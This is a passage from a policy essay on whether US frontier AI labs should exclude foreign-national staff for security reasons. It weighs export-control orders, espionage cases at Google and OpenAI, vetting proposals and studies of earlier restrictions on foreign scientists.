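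June 2 was a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, so some officials were already interested in restricting foreign staff before the dispute over the jailbreak began. But the companies stopped the proposal, and Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans to extend the controls to other models with similar hacking abilities.

A foreign researcher barred only from Anthropic's models could return to frontier work at OpenAI or Google if the new employer could arrange her visa. The United States would then keep her even though Anthropic had lost her. If the rule covered every US lab, she would have to choose between work that isn't restricted, waiting for a green card, and a job abroad.

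Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that a general rule could make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them at the major labs. This seems too strong. Labs could continue more slowly with staff who are US persons, and Commerce could license or exempt the others, as it did for Anthropic's staff within two weeks.

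Commerce might not need a new law to cover the whole industry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under classification 0Y521, a holding category for items with no entry of their own on the control list. Every developer would then know which abilities concerned the government. If the rule also included the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for permanent employees, it would restrict customers abroad without affecting most lab staff.

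Companies that buy access to models have foreign staff too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that a blunt restriction could "fracture teams" and slow the patching of security flaws. Commerce seems to have accepted this, since the June 26 letter also exempted the approved institutions' foreign employees.

Allied governments were also unhappy. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it kept the models from allies just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The Irish Times carried the article as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

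With OpenAI, the government made a request instead of sending an export-control letter. On June 26, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI complied by releasing GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government's approval was required only for customers, so OpenAI's foreign researchers could presumably keep working on the model. OpenAI still complained that such reviews were not sustainable. But for a lab with hundreds of foreign researchers, a list of approved customers is much less disruptive than a ban on foreign persons, and it deals more directly with the danger officials described in June, that outsiders would misuse the model.

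## Espionage cases and the argument for excluding by nationality

Commerce justified the June order by the risk that outsiders would misuse Anthropic's models. The argument for barring a lab's own foreign staff is about espionage, and it has four premises:

1. Frontier labs hold secrets worth stealing.
2. Employees can take them.
3. Foreign governments can compel or recruit some foreign nationals more easily than they can Americans.
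4. Excluding those people lowers the risk by more than it costs.

Few people dispute that employees could steal labs' secrets. People disagree about whether nationality predicts which employees are dangerous, and about how much harm excluding foreign nationals does.

### Secrets and who can reach them

Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, make the most alarming version of the security case in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at the top labs, and conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

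Most of this rests on anonymous interviews, and the published version has passages blacked out, so outsiders can't check it. The public incidents that Harris and Harris list are easier to verify, but most are hacks. For example, a Chinese group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to customers' data. A lab with only American staff would be just as exposed to those attacks.

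Discussing insider threats, Harris and Harris warn that a large fraction of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. They add that China also recruits people with family or financial ties to the mainland, including US citizens. If they are right, excluding people by nationality would miss some of those recruits.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. It makes no exception for citizens who live abroad. Supporters of restrictions conclude that a Chinese researcher's good character is irrelevant, because the Chinese government can order her to help.

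Chinese police can't arrest anyone in San Francisco, though, so the pressure on a researcher there would come mainly through her remaining ties to China, such as her parents, a flat or the chance to visit. A government willing to threaten someone's parents hardly needs a statute to do it, so the law probably matters more as evidence of what Beijing expects of its citizens than as a legal power.

Export-control categories are a poor fit for this argument. Like the June order, a rule against foreign persons would bar the British engineer but not the Chinese citizen with a green card, who is subject to the National Intelligence Law. It also would not cover a naturalised American whose parents live in Hangzhou, although officials there could put the same pressure on her. Clearance law fits better in both cases.

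### Linwei Ding at Google

On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom networking card. The trade secrets in the case concerned the hardware and software for training and running models, so an order like the one in June, which named two finished models, would not have covered them.

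While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company in China and acted as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before he resigned.

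Ding's lawyers told the jury that no evidence showed he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for China. One argued that he had apparently spent months intending to do things and had never done them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported that he later sought a new trial. In June 2026 a judge was still considering whether to throw out the economic espionage conviction, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer's economic espionage conviction debated again by US judge* (2026). Unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires intending the theft to benefit a foreign government or knowing that it will. The judge's decision therefore affects how well the case supports the argument about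 foreign states, but not whether the documents left Google's network.

Ding was born in China, but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't give his immigration status, so it is unclear whether a nationality rule would have stopped him. If he was on a work visa, a rule against foreign persons would have covered him, as long as it extended to technology for chips and data centres. If he had a green card, only a citizenship rule would have covered him. A clearance-style check when Google hired him in 2019 could not have found the theft or the Chinese start-up, because both came about three years later. Regular checks on outside business interests would have had a better chance of catching him, as would software that detected a steady flow of confidential files into a personal account.

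Prosecutors also portrayed Ding as acting out of ambition, and did not suggest that anyone in China threatened him or ordered him to act. Another jury convicted Ji Wang of economic espionage over defence research stolen from his employer. He wanted to start a business in China, according to the Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. These cases support the idea that China attracts people with valuable knowledge, but give little support to the idea that it compels them.

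### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and OpenAI fired him.

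According to the criminal complaint, office cameras had recorded the employee near the conference room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

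Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. They say that he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, and that more serious charges may follow, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

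The evidence of a foreign link comes mostly from a memo in which prosecutors argued that Alfozan should stay in jail. They wrote that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reported that he had also booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of his parental leave. Prosecutors say a Saudi military officer rebooked the family's flight out of the country after Alfozan's arrest. His lawyer says that the officer is a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem.

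A judge ordered Alfozan held in October. By late November he was free on bond, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked a judge to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, KQED reported in *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

Whatever the outcome, a rule against foreign persons would have made no difference here, because Alfozan had a green card and so would not have counted as one. He had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). A citizens-only rule would have helped only if it had kept him out of the building. He worked on OpenAI's product team, so under a rule that covered only model weights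 or classified projects, he could presumably have kept his job and his badge.

A clearance-style investigation might have raised questions about his part-time partnership in a venture fund for Middle Eastern technology companies, and about a group advising Saudi organisations that he said on a podcast he belonged to. None of that is illegal. Many honest immigrants advise institutions in their home countries and get job offers from them, and an investigator who rejected everyone with such a profile would turn away a lot of good engineers.

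### Citizens and green-card holders

Foreign governments also recruit Americans. Prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, and Ali Alzabarah used their jobs at Twitter to look up private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, and passed it to Saudi officials. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. He had also been charged with giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

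Other cases involve people outside the labs. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export advanced Nvidia chips to China (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). In another case, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with acting as unregistered agents of the Chinese government. One was a green-card holder in Oregon, whom export-control law treats as a US person.

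| Case | Rule against foreign persons | Citizens-only rule | Clearance-style check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted; conviction under challenge) | Only if he had no green card | Yes, unless he had become a citizen | Perhaps, if repeated after 2022 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (denies the charge) | No | Only if it kept him out of the building | Perhaps |
| Abouammo, Twitter (convicted) | No | No | Perhaps, through his finances |
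| Nvidia chips (charged) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The first two columns assume that the rule covered the person's job. In these few cases, a rule against foreign persons does worst. But a clearance-style check is rated no better than "perhaps", and warning signs are easy to spot in hindsight.

### How often spies are foreign nationals

The share of foreign nationals among espionage defendants is a poor guide to the risk they pose, because prosecutions reflect whom investigators look at. If foreign staff were twice as likely as their colleagues to pass secrets abroad, and investigators watched them five times as closely, they would appear about ten times as likely to do so in court records.

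The hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers shows how much this matters. Suppose each of its 800 US persons has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a spy, and the lab replaces its 200 foreign persons with US persons who carry the same risk. All of these rates are invented:

| Risk for a foreign person, relative to a US person | Chance of at least one spy before exclusion | Chance after exclusion |
|---|---|---|
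| The same | 39% | 39% |
| Twice as high | 45% | 39% |
| Ten times as high | 75% | 39% |

If the true ratio is ten, exclusion roughly halves the chance that the lab has a spy. If it is two, replacing a fifth of the lab's researchers lowers that chance by only about six percentage points. Even at a ratio of ten, on average 199 of the 200 excluded people would be innocent.

The bias can also run the other way, so that the cases understate the threat from states. Prosecutors catch people who make mistakes, such as uploading files to an account in their own name, and a trained agent of a foreign intelligence service would make fewer. A former CIA official told CNBC that the OpenAI case was "probably the tip of the iceberg", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). That may well be right, but nobody can work out a rate from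 it.

The table also leaves out how foreign services would adapt. If a lab employed only US persons, a foreign service that wanted the lab's secrets would try harder to recruit one of them or to hack the network, so the chance after exclusion would be higher than 39 percent.

### The Pentagon's declaration on Anthropic

The Pentagon has used the argument against Anthropic. In a declaration of March 17, 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, listed the company's reliance on staff with ties to China among the department's concerns about it. He filed the declaration in the litigation over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which shuts the company out of new defence contracts.

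The declaration contrasted Anthropic with other labs, but Anthropic's competitors have foreign staff too. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens, and said some were Chinese nationals. The companies differed more clearly over contract terms. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Anthropic had refused to let the military put its models to "all lawful use", and held out against mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. The foreign workforce was probably a supporting point in a dispute over contract terms.

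Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the government could stop buying the company's model if it didn't trust it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. Anthropic told the Financial Times in November that it strictly vets its staff, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which had agreed to move quickly, heard the case on May 19. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao seemed more sympathetic to the Pentagon's worry that the model is opaque and unpredictable. Nobody mentioned foreign staff in the exchanges that Axios reported. At the time, a separate ruling by a San Francisco court let Anthropic keep its contracts with other agencies while the litigation continued. No court had yet tested the claim that a lab's foreign workforce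 makes it a security risk.

### Objections to exclusion, and the best answers

The most common objection, that nationality is weak evidence about an individual, is correct, as the 199 innocent people in the example show. But clearance law has never required the government to show that the person it excludes is a spy. Officials resolve doubts against the applicant because a wrongly refused applicant loses a job, while trusting the wrong person can permanently expose a secret. A copy of a model's weights cannot be recalled, and one well-placed insider may be enough, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs was for the Soviet atomic programme.

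Exclusion also avoids a weakness of vetting, which is that investigators can ask about a researcher's loyalties today but cannot find out whether someone will threaten her mother in two years. If she grew up in China, American investigators may not be able to check much of her past either. If the danger comes from future pressure, where her family lives may be more informative than anything she says in an interview.

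Just Security objects that bans would push talented people towards foreign competitors, above all China. An excluded researcher would take with her years of experience that no export rule can erase. Supporters of restriction can reply that she would leave without the model weights, and that China's labs already have many capable researchers. The strength of the objection depends on how many excluded researchers would join foreign competitors, and espionage cases provide no evidence about that.

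Another objection is that basic security does more than a ban, and the cases support this fairly well. Google could have blocked the uploads to Ding's personal account. The conference room at OpenAI had no camera when someone installed the device, and OpenAI seems to have found it within days by looking. Unlike a ban, these measures also work against citizens. The best answer is that a lab can both improve its security and exclude foreign nationals. Labs are also under commercial pressure to skimp on security, and one former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he guessed the company expected at most a light penalty for doing it poorly.

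Together, these answers make a reasonable case for keeping a lab's few most dangerous assets away from people whom a hostile state could easily pressure, but a much weaker one for barring every foreign person from every frontier model. The British engineer is at little risk of such pressure, and most researchers never need to copy raw weights.

After the OpenAI arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire argued again that technology companies should focus on hiring US citizens. A lab that did this as a general policy would probably break the ban on citizenship discrimination, which protects most green-card holders. Mulligan had proposed the opposite in April, calling foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asking for a faster path to citizenship. Her plan would remove the legal barrier for many researchers, but some would still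 have parents in Hangzhou or Riyadh, so the security concern would remain about the same.

### Vetting by access

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose instead that labs match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do, as the government does for its own jobs. This vetting would be part of a lab's technology control plan. For the few most sensitive jobs, labs would use a detailed questionnaire that covers financial vulnerability as well as foreign ties. The SL5 Task Force, named after the highest of five security levels in RAND's report on protecting model weights, proposes a similar mix of graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls.

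This seems a better fit to the threat than nationality alone, since it would cover an American with gambling debts as well as a Chinese citizen with a green card. But it would not obviously have caught either of the engineers described above. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, which a lab concerned mainly with weights might have left in a lower tier. Alfozan had a mid-level job on a product team, so he would probably have had only a check of his status and of government watch lists. If the charge against him is true, he wanted conversation, which anyone with a badge can try to get.

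For the middle tier, Khawam and Schnabel would review the foreign contacts of everyone who queries unreleased models, which at a frontier lab means most researchers. Almost every Chinese researcher who phones home and visits at New Year has contacts that count under the ITAR's screening test. If reviewers treat these contacts as disqualifying, the system becomes in effect a ban by nationality. The review works only if reviewers can tell ordinary family ties from worrying connections, and most labs probably have few people who know how.

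California law makes it harder to buy that expertise. The disclosure rules for outside investigations that Tom Lyons complained about to the Senate come from the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override those procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else. That would help with counterintelligence, but the right to request a copy of the report also protects people against mistakes, such as when a lab rejects a researcher because an investigator confused her with someone of the same name.

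### What labs already do

The labs are already acting against espionage without waiting for Congress. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. OpenAI also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. At Meta, staff from outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

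These measures sort people by job, and none of the reported measures depends on nationality. They are hard to judge from outside because the descriptions come from the companies and people familiar with their plans. OpenAI already had separate areas for private and public meetings, according to the Financial Times, and the device still turned up in a room used by executives.

In its share-offering documents, Anthropic warns of two threats that a nationality rule would handle poorly. The first is applicants using false identities, who have already applied for jobs there and whom the company expects to see more of. If labs hired only Americans, these applicants would claim to be American. The second is that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. They could do this even to employees with no relatives abroad. In November 2026 prosecutors charged an alleged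 Russian agent with stalking and harassing employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company because of its help for Ukraine (ABC News, *Feds arrest alleged Russian agent they say stalked employees*, 2026).

After the arrest at OpenAI, employees discussed on the company's Slack whether it would lead the Trump administration to press OpenAI to stop hiring foreign nationals, according to the Washington Post report that Slashdot quotes.

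## Studies of earlier restrictions on foreign scientists

Researchers have measured how the wider scientific workforce reacted to several earlier government restrictions, which espionage cases can't show. None of the studies follows employees of frontier labs. The closest precedent is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage from 2018 to 2022.

### The China Initiative

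The Initiative looked for espionage in universities as well as companies. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Some of the prosecutions failed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) wrote that the Initiative had found very little, if any, evidence of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. The Initiative didn't bar anyone from research because of their nationality, so studies of it are mostly about scientists leaving rather than being excluded.

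Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, used a database of scientific papers to find people with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later from one abroad. They counted 19,955 such moves between 2010 and 2021. The totals and percentages below come from a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *Reverse Brain Drain?*

| | 2010 | 2021 |
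|---|---|---|
| Left the United States | 900 | 2,621 |
| Moved to mainland China or Hong Kong | 48% (about 430) | 67% (about 1,760) |
| Moved elsewhere | 52% (about 470) | 33% (about 860) |

Departures rose by 75 percent after the Initiative began, but they had already been rising for years. If the 75 percent is measured from 2018, about 1,500 people left that year, after growth of 6 or 7 percent a year since 2010. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than actually did. The Initiative may have contributed to the difference, but so may the pandemic and China's growing research budgets, and the study has no comparison group to help separate their effects.

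The counts also depend heavily on the method. Another study, described in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), found that 1,409 ethnically Chinese scientists returned to China from all countries in 2022. That is fewer than Xie and colleagues' figures imply for the United States alone in 2021.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22. Sixty-one percent had considered leaving the country and 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. People upset by the Initiative were probably more likely to answer, and considering a move is very different from making one. Most of the Chinese-educated AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States.

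The answers about federal money may be more useful for predicting the effects of a government takeover. Among researchers with federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those who intended to avoid applying said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. If the federal government ran a frontier lab, every researcher there would depend on it, and those who needed clearances would have to disclose much more about their families and finances than a grant application requires.

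### Scientists with Chinese collaborators

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the disclosed investigations involved 214 scientists, and 90 percent concerned money or activities in China.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had collaborated only with people in other countries. After 2018 the first group published about 2 percent fewer medical papers than expected from the second group's trend, and citations to all their papers fell by about 10 percent.

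Very few of the 35,140 scientists can have been under investigation. The fall was no larger at universities with publicly reported cases. Overall, it was about the same for Asian and non-Asian scientists, although Asian scientists' NIH-funded work suffered more. An enforcement campaign aimed at a few hundred people seems to have affected thousands of others. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Several said they had lost equipment, students or their best line of research as a result.

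Supporters of the investigations wanted China to have less access to American research, so they could fairly count some of the lost collaboration as a success. But collaboration was also lost in fields that don't matter for national security.

The main weakness of the study is that the pandemic could explain part of the decline. China's border closures would have hurt scientists with Chinese collaborators more than others, whatever the NIH did. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, but papers published that year were still being cited in 2020 and 2021. Jia and colleagues also can't tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it.

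Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, but included engineering, computing and physics, which are closer to frontier AI. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 who had worked only with other countries. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. Those with Chinese co-authors also received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year. Those who stopped publishing were concentrated in engineering and computing, and in mathematics and the physical sciences.

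Many scientists changed topics instead of stopping publishing. Changing topics limited their funding losses in less sensitive fields, but not in fields such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors, where scientists were most likely to stop publishing.

The three-point gap is hard to interpret for AI because the study counts anyone who goes three years without publishing a paper as having left science. A computer scientist who left her university in 2019 to do secret work at OpenAI would count as a loss, even though she was still in the United States doing frontier AI research. The pandemic is a problem for this study too.

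Any such effect adds to ordinary turnover, which is considerable. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked the dissertations of US-trained science and engineering PhDs to their later papers. Among those who kept publishing, 25 percent had left the country within 15 years, and the figure for AI was between 20 and 30 percent. The overall rate has been stable for decades.

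Some of the leavers were Americans, but even if every leaver had been a foreign national, no more than about a quarter of the foreign graduates would have left within five years. At that rate, up to 50 of the hypothetical lab's 200 foreign persons would leave the country within five years without any new restriction. An extra three percentage points, as in Li and colleagues' study, would be six more people. It would be easy to miss an effect that small in a lab's staff figures, or to blame a new rule for departures that would have happened anyway.

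### Visa limits and jobs abroad

A company that can't get a visa for a foreign engineer can hire an American, employ the engineer in another country or leave the job empty. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, linked H-1B visa records to data on US multinationals to find out what companies did after the visa cap tightened in 2004.

Companies that depended heavily on foreign skilled workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 percent more than less dependent companies, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). On average, multinationals hired about 40 people abroad for every 100 visa rejections, and the most globalised hired about 90. They may have left some of the remaining jobs empty rather than hiring Americans. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Glennon acknowledges that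 H-1B workers may displace some Americans, but argues that restricting their visas still encourages companies to move jobs abroad.

The main weakness is that the companies most dependent on visas may have had other reasons to expand abroad faster. They were also hiring for many kinds of skilled jobs, few of which would have been as hard to fill as a senior post at a frontier lab.

This research is a better guide to how visa fees would affect the labs than to how access bans would. OpenAI could respond to a $100,000 visa fee by employing a researcher in London. The June order required a licence for foreign persons anywhere in the world, so a similar order would close off that option unless it exempted the lab's foreign offices.

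American chipmakers have faced something closer to an access ban, because they need deemed-export licences before Chinese engineers can work on certain technologies. Slower government approvals affected hundreds of jobs at companies including Intel, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries, according to industry insiders cited in Lin's *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*. The companies feared losing candidates they considered critical.

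### The October 2022 rule on US persons in China

In October 2022 the Commerce Department did to Chinese chipmakers roughly what it would later do to Anthropic. A rule published on October 7 required US persons, wherever they lived, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. It took effect on October 12. Companies reacted very quickly:

- Over the weekend before the rule took effect, engineers from the toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron began leaving Chinese plants, according to a Taiwanese report cited by Asia Times.
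- On October 12 the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its US staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers.
- By October 13 Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, had told its American employees to stop their research immediately, as Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, reported.
- By October 25 the memory-chip maker YMTC had asked all its US persons to leave, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022).

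Jeong's *What about US export controls* cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 Americans in senior executive posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. A senior YMTC engineer said that some of the Americans there had been key to the company's breakthroughs, but that there was "no other way around" their leaving. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed chipmaker in Shanghai was negotiating the exit of several Americans who would not give up their US passports. In the meantime, it had told its American staff to work from home and had withdrawn a job offer to another American.

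When a rule applies to people based on their legal status, employers can remove them within days. The China Project says it is inaccurate to claim that every American in China's chip industry had to resign, and Cao points out in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that the US rule did not mention employment. Americans could move to other duties or apply for a licence, though the Commerce Department expected to refuse most applications. They could also renounce their citizenship, but many had families and assets in the United States, according to Pandaily.

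Employers also excluded more people than the rule required. Commerce defined the covered plants by their technology and published no list, so the American toolmakers withdrew support staff from nearly every Chinese foundry they served. A frontier lab that received a vague order would probably be just as cautious.

This evidence comes from press reports, with no comparison group and no reliable total of departures. It was unclear how many people YMTC lost. Chinese plants also lost access to new equipment, spare parts and software updates at about the same time, so nobody can say how much damage the loss of the Americans did by itself.

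The people affected were also in a different position from foreign staff at a US lab. An American who lost a job at a Chinese chip plant had the right to live and work in the United States, where chipmakers wanted experienced engineers, whereas a Chinese researcher who loses her job at a US lab might have to leave the country where she has built her life.

### German universities after 1933

None of these studies shows what happens to the people who remain when a team suddenly loses some of its best members. The best evidence on that comes from Nazi Germany, which expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics from its universities.

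The German dismissals were morally far worse than the present American restrictions. A law of April 1933 removed people for their politics or for having a Jewish grandparent, as an early step in a persecution that ended in mass murder. American export and clearance rules are based on legal status and personal risk, allow exceptions, and can leave a researcher with her job, salary and a path to citizenship. Economists study the dismissals because the government did not choose whom to dismiss according to how productive their colleagues were, which makes it easier to isolate the effect on those colleagues.

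In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. The government dismissed about 14 percent of the physicists, 13 percent of the chemists and 18 percent of the mathematicians in 1933 and 1934. Scientists in departments that lost nobody formed the comparison group.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that losing colleagues in the same department had no detectable effect on the output of the scientists who stayed, even when the lost colleagues were very good. But the 2008 draft found that losing a co-author reduced an average scientist's output by 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry if the two had written together in the previous four years, and had no such effect otherwise. The co-author estimates deserve less weight because the published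 abstract doesn't include them.

A later study, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016), found that departments as a whole did suffer. A 10 percent loss of scientific talent lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. A 10 percent loss of facilities to wartime bombing lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. The two findings on the loss of scientists are compatible if departments lost the work of those dismissed and never found equally good replacements, while most of those who stayed worked much as before.

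The main weakness of this evidence is that the work was so different. A German mathematician in 1933 could write papers alone, whereas training a frontier model takes a large team working on the same code. Researchers at a lab are therefore probably more like co-authors than like professors in the same department. Suppose the hypothetical lab lost all 200 of its foreign persons, everyone had contributed equally, and each of the remaining 800 became 12.5 percent less productive. The lab's output would fall by 30 percent, compared with 20 percent if the remaining staff were unaffected. This is only an illustration, but a count of the people barred could understate the damage in this way.

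Departures can also spread through professional networks. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they had ties to people who had left early, and that the early émigrés helped others move to the same places. If a few researchers barred from a US lab found good jobs in London or Beijing, they could help former colleagues follow them.

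### What carries over to frontier labs

Researchers at frontier labs should be less likely than university researchers to leave voluntarily, because their pay is high. Pay packages in Silicon Valley are frequently double or triple those in China, according to Times Higher Education. A professor may gain a larger research budget by moving to Beijing, but a lab employee may have to give up very valuable unvested shares. High pay is less likely to keep researchers whom a rule bars from using a lab's models, because the lab has little reason to keep paying them such high salaries.

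Labs also have few staff, so averages over thousands of scientists are a poor guide. Losing one exceptional person barely changes the average in a sample of 35,140, but at a lab that person might be in charge of training the next model.

Researchers disagree about how much China gains from scientists who return. CSET argues that the most accomplished Chinese scientists abroad are less likely to go back, and that those who do may become less productive on average. According to the Stanford center's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a 2026 working paper found that returnees improve their local collaborators' work. The quality of the collaborators' papers, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the year they worked together and roughly 15 percent three years later. Both could be right, since a returnee might publish less while teaching colleagues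 a great deal, and the teaching matters more to a US lab worried about a rival.

Shvadron and colleagues give one reason to worry less about departures, which is that American patent owners keep drawing on the work of scientists who leave. They account for about 70 percent of patent citations to work that scientists publish before leaving the United States, and about 50 percent of citations to work they publish afterwards. But this benefit depends on publication, and a US lab would learn little from a former employee who kept her training methods secret.

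Computing power is probably the biggest difference between frontier labs and the universities in these studies. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and persistent fall in output. A researcher who kept her job but lost access to frontier models and the computers that train them would be in a similar position.

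The need for computing power discourages AI researchers from leaving the US by choice, because few employers abroad can match what an American lab offers. But it would encourage researchers barred from every US frontier model to leave, since they could continue the same work only at one of the few well-equipped labs abroad, some of which are in China. Most scientists under suspicion during the China Initiative could stay at their universities and change topics. Studies of that period therefore probably understate how many excluded AI researchers would eventually leave the country, and may overstate how many of their unaffected colleagues would.

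## Weapons programmes that relied on foreign-born scientists

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, worked quickly and in secret, and many of its leading scientists were foreign-born. Supporters of a state-run AI project cite it as proof that a government can develop a powerful technology this way, while critics point to the foreign-born scientists. But the project let many of those scientists in by making exceptions, and a few of the people it trusted were spies.

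### Enemy aliens on the bomb project

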